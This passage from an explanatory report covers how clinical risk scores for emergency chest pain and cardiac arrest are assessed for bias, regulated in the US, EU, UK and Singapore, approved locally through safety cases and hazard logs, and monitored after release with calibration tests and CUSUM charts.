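The recordings varied in length, which affects at least one of the sixteen variability measures, a count of how often the gap between beats changes by more than 50 milliseconds. A 30-minute recording of the same heart would give a count about six times as high as a 5-minute one. If staff monitored sicker patients for longer, the model could have learned from the length of the recording instead of from heartbeat variability.

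Overall, there is high concern about how the team built the model and a high risk of bias in its reported accuracy. Assessors can still give a model without external validation a low risk of bias if its developers used a large dataset and tested it internally, but a dataset with 43 arrests is too small to qualify. The rating means that readers shouldn't rely on the reported AUROC, though it may still be correct.

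Applicability depends on who wants to use the score. The study is a fair match for urgent daytime patients with a normal heart rhythm but a poor one for a chest-pain clinic, since few of the patients who had an arrest had a cardiovascular diagnosis.

It can be unfair to judge an old study by a new standard. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because the new one would mostly have penalised early studies for omitting details that nobody then expected them to report. This concern matters less here because most of the unfavourable answers come from things the 2012 paper openly reports, such as the office-hours recruitment and the choice of cut-offs.

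### United States

Neither checklist has legal force. In the United States, the main legal question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that definition, and the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, reissued its guidance on the exemption on 29 January 2026. To escape device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

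1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. The professional can review the basis for the recommendation independently and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

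The guidance is not binding, but its examples show how the FDA would probably treat a cardiac score:

| Software | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one recommendation is clinically appropriate |
| Uses the same measurements to predict an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to review the advice |
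| Uses five successive gaps between heartbeats to flag an irregular rhythm | Device | Analyses a pattern |
| Uses reported ECG changes and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks | Device | Specific and urgent |
| Uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration | Device | Analyses a pattern, and is urgent |

The first example changes FDA policy. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific condition as a device function. The new guidance does not exempt all scores, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, but it gives several examples that the FDA will not regulate.

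Time-critical scores don't get this relief. The FDA reasons that people rely too readily on automated advice, and more so when they have to act quickly. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing in March, FDA officials explained that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion, and that the 24-hour score fails for that reason. Some examples in the guidance still cite urgency under both the third and fourth criteria, so developers may find the distinction hard to apply.

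The 2012 Singapore score would clearly be a device, because it analyses an ECG signal. It would probably also fail the fourth criterion, on urgency. A 30-day chest-pain score that a doctor fills in by hand is harder to classify, because the guidance gives no cut-off between "the next 24 hours" and "future". But the fourth criterion concerns the urgency of the decision rather than the period of the prediction, so if a doctor uses a 30-day score to decide within the hour whether to send someone home, the software is probably still a device.

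Most developers of moderate-risk devices then seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device can go through the De Novo route. Neither route has a general requirement for a randomised trial, data from several hospitals or a minimum number of patients. The FDA can set tests for a particular type of device and ask for more data, but the evidence mainly has to suit the claimed use.

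### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two European laws that apply to a cardiac score, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how much the software influences the decision, so a score that helps doctors manage a critical condition would usually be class IIb, and one that makes the diagnosis itself would be class III.

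An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence appropriate to the device and its purpose. For class III devices, that evidence normally includes a clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients), which need not be randomised. The regulation sets no minimum number of patients or hospitals.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes a medical device that uses AI as "high-risk" if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Nearly every machine-learning score for emergency care does. The device's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the place and setting where people will use it. Of the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to addressing the single-hospital problem, but a manufacturer could still meet it with data from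 one hospital if it claimed the device was only for use in similar settings.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the original law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the start date for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among these products and explains that the standards and assessment systems were not ready. Stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and education have an earlier start date of 2 December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

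### United Kingdom and Singapore

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, which follow older European directives. Much decision-support software falls into class I, the lowest, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. Software that analyses an ECG to diagnose patients or monitor vital functions can be class IIa or IIb, which requires an independent assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into the higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to track problems after sale. Hospitals in England must separately document the safety of the software they use.

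Singapore's Health Sciences Authority sorts medical devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D, and put aiTriage in class C. Manufacturers of AI devices must describe their training and test data and show that the output is clinically valid for its stated purpose.

| | Likely class of an emergency cardiac score | Several hospitals or a minimum sample? | Trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually class II | No general rule | Not usually |
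| European Union | IIb, or III if it makes the diagnosis | No fixed number | Class III normally needs a clinical investigation |
| Great Britain | I to IIb | No fixed number | No general rule |
| Singapore | C, judging by aiTriage | No fixed number | No general rule |

A manufacturer with data from one hospital can therefore often improve its chance of approval by stating a narrow use for the score, such as supporting a doctor's judgment in adults with a normal heart rhythm. Hospitals should read the stated use before buying, because staff can easily end up using the score on all patients.

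### Good Machine Learning Practice

Regulators in these four jurisdictions share ten principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published them in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which all four belong, adopted a revised version in 2025.

Several of the principles address the faults of small single-hospital models. Developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, and choose a model design that suits the available data. They should test the device under realistic clinical conditions and assess how well staff perform with it, not just the algorithm alone. They should also give users clear information and monitor the model after release.

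The 2012 study would fall short of the principles on representative patients and testing with staff. But the principles set no numerical thresholds, so a developer with 43 events and one with 4,300 could both say they had followed them. A regulator has to decide case by case what "representative" means.

### Scores that a hospital builds for itself

Many prediction models never reach a device regulator because the hospitals that built them don't sell them. This may be partly why Moons and colleagues call the use of prediction models "largely unregulated".

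The European Union has the clearest rules. A hospital there can make and use its own device without a notified body if it has a quality management system, documents the device's design and performance, and reviews experience from its use. The hospital must also publish a declaration about the device, justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and keep the device within its own legal entity. Because no notified body is involved, an in-house score would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act by this route.

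Using the score in only one institution avoids the problem of applying it in unfamiliar hospitals, but the dataset is still small. A hospital with data on 43 cardiac arrests could meet the conditions with a model whose risk estimates for individual patients are very unstable, unless its own quality system checked for this.

In Great Britain, device law has mostly not applied to products that a hospital makes and uses within the same legal entity. American rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exemption covers a score used across a large hospital system. In both countries, much of the responsibility therefore falls on the hospital that built the model, which may also be the least willing to find fault with it.

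### How much evidence approved devices had

Studies of American approvals suggest that regulators often accept limited evidence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use existing data, and 93 summaries reported no test at more than one site. Fifty-nine gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300 patients.

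A sample of 300 patients can be enough for some purposes. It contains 100 events if a third of the patients have the event, as in the 2016 Singapore chest-pain study, but about 14 at the 4.6% event rate of the 2012 study.

Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked at 521 authorised devices in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and a randomised trial for only 22 (4%). Both studies relied on public information, so the FDA may have seen unpublished evidence. Hospitals, however, have to choose between products using the same public information as the studies.

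*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices (6%) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

The devices also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that more validation would have prevented the recalls. The 6% figure is a poor guide to how many devices work badly. A recall can be for a minor software fix, and a score that slowly becomes miscalibrated may never be recalled because no single failure draws attention to it.

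### Whether to demand more before approval

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that scores often do worse in new hospitals. A regulator who saw only the southern results of the Taiwanese heart attack model, for example, would have had no reason to worry. Once a device is on sale, its maker has less reason to pay for a study that might show it doesn't work. Hospitals could run their own tests, but most have too few cardiac events to test a score well.

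Critics argue that regulation already goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only gave more time without fixing this. In the United States, Senator Bill Cassidy complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

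The worry about delay is reasonable if approval requires a randomised trial. RAPIDxAI took almost four years from registration to results. The aiTriage trial still has no published results, so requiring them before approval would have kept the device off the market for at least four years, and patients would have missed any benefit from it during that time.

Trials are also easier for companies with money to run. Showing that aiTriage's extra discharges are safe would take about 3,100 discharged patients, and the S$250,000 grant that paid for its prototypes would have covered about S$80 per patient. But a large company isn't necessarily a safer supplier. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, although they may sell more units and so find more faults.

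These objections are much weaker against requiring one external validation with enough events. Five hospitals that each recorded arrests as often as the Singapore team did could collect the necessary 100 arrests in about a year. Validating a 30-day chest-pain score could take as few as 300 patients. Neither test would show that the score helps patients, but either could reveal serious miscalibration before thousands of doctors start using the score.

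A regulator could then approve the score for a limited period and require a trial as a condition of renewal. This would get useful tools to patients sooner, but only if the regulator were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had already paid for and built into their routines.

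## The safety case, local approval and monitoring

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a score, but each hospital has to decide whether to use it on its own patients. A safety case is one way to make that decision and record the reasons. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, the nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. A safety case usually has to show that the people responsible have understood and dealt with every relevant risk. A compliance-based approach instead assumes that a technology is safe if it meets certain technical standards. That isn't enough for a chest-pain score, which could meet every standard and still help send home a patient who is having a heart attack. *Artificial intelligence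 in health care* adds that writing down the safety argument exposes unstated assumptions.

### The English standards and the York method

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals that use their products. Both require a safety case, a hazard log (a list of what could go wrong and how to prevent it) and a clinical safety officer to oversee the work.

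The current versions of DCB0129 (4.2) and DCB0160 (3.2) date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Hospitals must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created that stronger duty, and it will probably apply to future versions. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards, and all of them found serious gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants also thought monitoring after launch needed strengthening. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. As of early December, the 2018 versions still seem to apply.

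A method from the University of York, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers part of what the standards leave out. It has six stages, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe as follows:

1. Define what the model does, where people will use it and which safety requirements it has to meet.
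2. Turn those requirements into measurable targets for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how the developers built and chose the model.
5. Verify the model on data kept separate from its development.
6. Show that it remains safe once installed, and monitor it.

The first two stages turn a vague aim into requirements a hospital can test. In Paterson and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, stage 1 turns obeying stop signs into a requirement to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Stage 2 turns the car's requirements into a target for the model, a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, even in rain, fog or poor light. For a chest-pain score, the aim of not sending home patients who are having heart attacks has to become a limit on the event rate among low-score patients. The model has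 to stay within that limit when conditions vary, for example when a troponin test reads slightly high.

AMLAS needs some adapting for risk scores. Paterson and colleagues ideally want the same number of examples of every class, but balancing patients with and without an event makes the predicted risks far too high unless the developers recalibrate. They also recommend verification data with extra difficult cases. Those cases help find failures, but developers have to measure calibration on the usual mix of patients.

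There is little evidence yet that AMLAS makes patients safer. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment, so the method can at least be used in medicine. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS, and they list how to set precise safety metrics as an open question.

### A safety case for early discharge

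A hypothetical emergency department scores 100 patients with chest pain a month, of whom 4.6% have a heart attack or die within 30 days. The score uses age, medical history, the ECG and two troponin tests. It puts 60 of the patients below a 1% risk, and doctors can send those 60 home after two hours instead of eight. The top claim of the safety case is that sending them home early is acceptably safe, because fewer than 1% of them have a heart attack or die within 30 days.

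The claim holds only under these conditions of use:

- The patient is an adult with chest pain, a normal heart rhythm and no ECG signs of a heart attack.
- Both troponin results come from the assay on which the hospital tested the score.
- The software has every input, and otherwise gives no score.
- A senior doctor agrees to the discharge and is free to overrule the score.
- The patient knows which symptoms mean they should come back.

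Barreñada and colleagues argue that algorithms should inform care rather than dictate it, which supports the condition about a senior doctor. They also suggest withholding a prediction when its effective sample size is below 10 patients. The hospital could add this as a condition if the manufacturer can calculate the effective sample size.

Five further claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
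|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the developers used patients like this hospital's | An audit of the patients, assay and number of events | Too few events, or no data on a group the hospital plans to score |
| **Model:** patients with low scores really are at low risk | Tests at other hospitals and on this hospital's past patients | An event rate above 1% in low-score patients, or in a large subgroup of them |
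| **Workflow:** the right score reaches the doctor in time | A silent run on live patients | Late scores, mixed-up records, or a blank that looks like a low score |
| **Staff:** doctors treat the score as one piece of evidence | Supervised use and records of how often doctors overrule it | Doctors discharging patients with worrying symptoms because the score is low |
| **Monitoring:** the hospital would notice if the score became unsafe | A plan with limits and named staff | Too few events to detect serious harm in a reasonable time |

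The people who write a safety case usually want to use the product, so someone with no stake in it should try to refute each claim. At a small hospital, the claim about monitoring is the easiest to refute.

### The hazard log

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, an NHS companion to AMLAS, warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly without clinicians. One technique it lists is to work through "what if" questions, such as what happens if the second troponin result is late. For the hypothetical score, the log would include at least these four hazards, any of which could lead to a death:

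| Hazard | How it could happen | Controls | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score misses a heart attack | The patient arrives before troponin has had time to rise | A second troponin test, senior review and clear advice on returning | Any heart attack or death within 30 days of early discharge |
| An input is missing | A result is late and the software assumes a normal value | The software displays "no score" until every input arrives | Any score based on an incomplete record |
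| A doctor trusts a low score too much | A busy doctor sees "0.4%" and stops asking about symptoms | Doctors record their own judgement first, and train on cases the score got wrong | Doctors almost never overrule the score |
| Staff use the score on an excluded patient | The patient has atrial fibrillation, which the triage nurse did not record | The software checks the rhythm, and the screen lists the exclusions | Excluded patients in a monthly check of 20 records |

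The hazard log has to be updated after launch. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard found while an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use. The tool could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the tissue as cancerous, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

### From data audit to limited release

The hospital should write down its criteria for passing a score before it sees any results. Otherwise, staff who have spent months on the score will be tempted to accept whatever it achieves. The table shows whether each criterion comes from a standard or is a judgement that another hospital could reasonably make differently.

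| Step | Evidence | Criterion set in advance | Basis | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data audit | Description of the development data, and two years of local records | Same assay and event definition, and less than 5% of any input missing | Judgement | Cardiologist and data analyst | Fix the data or reject the score |
| 2. Document check | Manufacturer's safety case, hazard log and device approval | All complete and valid for early discharge | Standard (DCB0129) and device law | Clinical safety officer | Wait for the documents or reject the score |
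| 3. Test on past patients | About 2,400 patients with 110 events, including 1,440 low scores | O:E from 0.8 to 1.25, slope from 0.8 to 1.2, and at most 7 events among low scores | Judgement | Statistician and head of emergency care | Recalibrate and test on other patients, or reject the score |
| 4. Silent run | Three months of live scores | 95% of scores within ten minutes of the second troponin result, and none from incomplete data | Judgement | Heads of emergency care and IT | Fix the fault and repeat |
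| 5. Approval | The hospital's own safety case and hazard log | Both complete, with no unacceptable risk left | Standard (DCB0160), but the hospital defines "unacceptable" | Clinical safety officer and medical director | No use on patients |
| 6. Supervised use | 100 patients, with a senior doctor checking each decision | No discharge breaks the conditions of use | Judgement | Head of emergency care | Change the training or the screen, and repeat |
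| 7. Limited release | The first 360 patients who go home early | Fewer than 5 heart attacks or deaths within 30 days | Judgement | Medical director | Return to eight hours of observation and investigate |

Neither criterion taken from a standard includes a number, so the hospital has to choose its own numbers and check what the resulting tests can detect. In step 3, seven events among 1,440 low-score patients would give a one-sided upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.9%, and eight would give one just over 1%. If the true event rate among low-score patients were 0.3%, the score would pass about 93% of the time, but at 0.5% it would pass only 57% of the time, so failing this step doesn't prove that a score is unsafe.

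Strict limits can reject a well-calibrated score by chance. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* recommends a calibration slope between 0.90 and 1.10. With 110 events and an AUROC of about 0.78, a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured slope outside that range about 30% of the time.

Most of the past patients in step 3 stayed for eight hours, so limited release is the first test of what happens when similar patients leave after two. If the true event rate is 0.5%, the limit of five events would wrongly stop the release about 4% of the time. If the rate is 2%, it would stop the release 84% of the time.

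Many models already in use would have had difficulty passing step 3. In their 2025 review of 56 implemented models, Saelmans and colleagues found that only 15 (27%) had been externally validated, and only six of those validations assessed calibration. Developers had assessed calibration when building 18 of the models (32%). The impact of 38 models (68%) had been studied, but none of these studies was a pragmatic randomised trial. The review could include only published models, and hospitals may be less likely to publish failures.

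Two hospital groups accounted for a quarter of the 56 models, and both had set up teams of clinicians, data scientists and IT specialists early on. A hospital without such a team may struggle to carry out these steps.

### Monitoring with few events

After release, the hospital can check the model's inputs first, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats changes in the data and loss of accuracy as separate problems with separate statistical tests. If 2% of patients usually have no troponin result, a month with 100 patients should include about two missing results. Seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one such month in 100, so the hospital should then check the laboratory feed.

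Drift, a change in the model's inputs, may be harmless, for example when a new clinic starts sending younger patients. Predicted risks can also become wrong when the inputs have not changed, for instance because treatment has improved.

The hospital should also track how many patients fall below the 1% threshold and how often doctors overrule the score. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overruled it, and two had planned structured monitoring of adverse events.

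Calibration takes much longer to check. With 100 scored patients a month and a 4.6% event rate, the hospital sees about 4.6 events a month. By the earlier approximation for O:E, a margin of 20% takes 96 events:

| Margin for O:E | Events needed | One hospital | Ten similar hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 3 months | 10 days |
| ±30% | 43 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| ±20% | 96 | 21 months | 2 months |
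| ±10% | 384 | 7 years | 8 months |

Each figure needs another 30 days for the last outcomes to arrive. In 21 months, about 1,260 patients would have gone home early.

A hospital can detect a large change much sooner if it doesn't try to measure O:E precisely. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper about AI systems that check other clinical AI, describes risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts, which add up departures from expected performance. To look for a doubling of the odds, the chart starts at zero and changes after each patient:

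new total = max(0, old total + W)

W = ln 2 − ln(1 + p) if the patient has an event, and −ln(1 + p) if not

Here p is the patient's predicted risk. An event in a patient with a 0.5% risk adds 0.69, while one in a patient with a 40% risk adds only 0.36, because the event is less surprising. If the hospital investigated whenever the total reached 3, and every patient had the average risk, a standard approximation suggests that the chart would detect a doubling of the odds after about 140 patients, or six weeks, with a false alarm about every 16 months. It would be poor at detecting a 20% increase in the odds, because the total would still tend to fall towards zero.

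Any chart will be slow to detect a problem among low-score patients, the group that matters most here, because they have few events. If the 60 low-score patients a month have an event rate of 0.5%, the hospital will see about one event every three months. Senior staff should therefore review each event and ask whether the score influenced the discharge.

### Pooled monitoring

Pooling results with other hospitals is the best way to make up for having few patients, and it doesn't require sharing patient records. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that needs only four totals for each risk group: the number of patients, the observed events, the expected events and a measure of their variance. In simulations, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. The hypothetical hospital would take 20 months to score that many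 patients, but pooling with nine similar hospitals would shorten this to two months. The test would be less sensitive for a rarer event. The paper recommends restarting the totals each month or quarter to follow drift, since years of good results could otherwise hide a recent problem.

A pooled average can also hide a poor result at one hospital. If nine hospitals have an O:E ratio of 1 and the tenth has a ratio of 2, the pooled ratio is only 1.1. The group should therefore keep each hospital's results separate and compare them with the other hospitals' results to judge how unusual they are.

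Suppose one hospital expected 27.6 events in six months but had 40, a ratio of 1.45. If the hospitals' true ratios usually vary by about 20% around 1, weighting the local result and the group average by their precision gives a ratio of 1.26, with an interval from about 0.98 to 1.6. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a problem because the interval includes 1.

The hospitals also need to use the same version of the score, define events in the same way and follow up patients equally well.

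*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* proposes data augmentation, which adds records to a small hospital's own, to help such hospitals recalibrate. The added records may make the recalibration less noisy, but a hospital can tell that it has started to miss heart attacks only from real events among its own patients.

### How using a score changes the outcomes

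Even with plenty of events, the results can mislead, because doctors act on the score, which changes patients' outcomes. The table shows 1,000 patients, 600 with low scores and 400 with high scores. The score predicts 3 events in the low group and 43 in the high group.

| What happens after release | Events in the low group | Events in the high group | AUROC | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discharge is safe and nothing else changes | 3 | 43 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
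| Early discharge leads to untreated heart attacks | 9 | 43 | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| High scores lead to harmful procedures | 3 | 55 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| High scores lead to effective treatment | 3 | 28 | 0.76 | 0.7 |

Harmful procedures produce the highest AUROC, because the extra events happen to patients the score already ranked as high risk. Effective treatment lowers the AUROC and makes the score seem to overestimate risk. Unsafe early discharge also lowers the AUROC, but the overall O:E ratio barely changes, even though events in the low-score group have tripled. The hospital would see that problem only if it calculated O:E separately for low-score patients.

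*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern mathematically in a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and where either everyone or nobody was treated before the score was introduced. If everyone used to be treated and now only high-risk patients are, a fall in AUROC means the score has done harm. If nobody used to be treated and now high-risk patients are, the same fall means the score has helped. A hospital therefore can't interpret a change in AUROC without knowing how treatment changed.

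They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed patients' outcomes, and they conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong for early discharge, where the score is meant to shorten hospital stays. If low-score patients do just as well when sent home after two hours as after eight, the score has saved them six hours in hospital.

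Recalibration can make this kind of harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. In this example, doctors offer ECMO, a form of life support, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After enough such deaths, the updated model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, and doctors have even less reason to offer them ECMO.

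A chest-pain score can create a milder version of this loop if the outcome it predicts includes procedures to open arteries. A high score leads to a scan, the scan leads to a stent, and the stent counts as a correct prediction. The hospital should count procedures separately from deaths and heart attacks.

Balcarcel and colleagues regard trials that randomise hospitals or teams as the clearest way to separate a score's effect from its accuracy. Another option is a model that predicts each patient's risk under a stated treatment, but this requires trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. At a minimum, the hospital should record the score's recommendation, what the doctor did and when the patient left.

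### Changes and withdrawal

The safety case applies to one version of the score in one setting, so a change to either can invalidate it. A new troponin assay, a different threshold or a shorter observation period matters as much as new software. The NHS guidance recommends that the manufacturer and the hospital agree in advance who will make changes and who will check that the safety requirements are still met.

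The amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new screen layout needs a check with staff, while a recalibrated score needs a test on patients whose data were not used to recalibrate it. Adding a predictor creates a new model, which should go back to step 1. When the manufacturer releases an update, the hospital can run it silently alongside the old version and examine every patient whom the two versions place on opposite sides of the threshold.

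Updates seem to be rare and poorly documented. Saelmans and colleagues found that developers had updated seven models (13%), but found the time from development to update for only one, which was two years. They recommend deciding when and how to update a model before it goes into use.

The hospital also needs rules for withdrawing the score. Staff should switch it off immediately if it shows one patient's result for another or calculates a risk from missing data. They should investigate a CUSUM alarm before withdrawing the score, because the cause may be a change in patients or in how the hospital records events. A fall in AUROC alone is a poor reason to withdraw the score, since it may mean that treatment is working.

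Switching off a tool can also cause harm if staff depend on it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends checking the fallback before release. Here the fallback is eight hours of observation, so switching off the score would add six hours for each of 60 patients a month, or about 12 hours of bed time a day. If the department has already given up that bed time, it may keep using a score it no longer trusts.

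After withdrawing a risk score for safety reasons, the hospital should contact patients who recently went home with a low score, starting with those affected by the fault. It should also tell the manufacturer and the regulator, because other hospitals may be using the same version.
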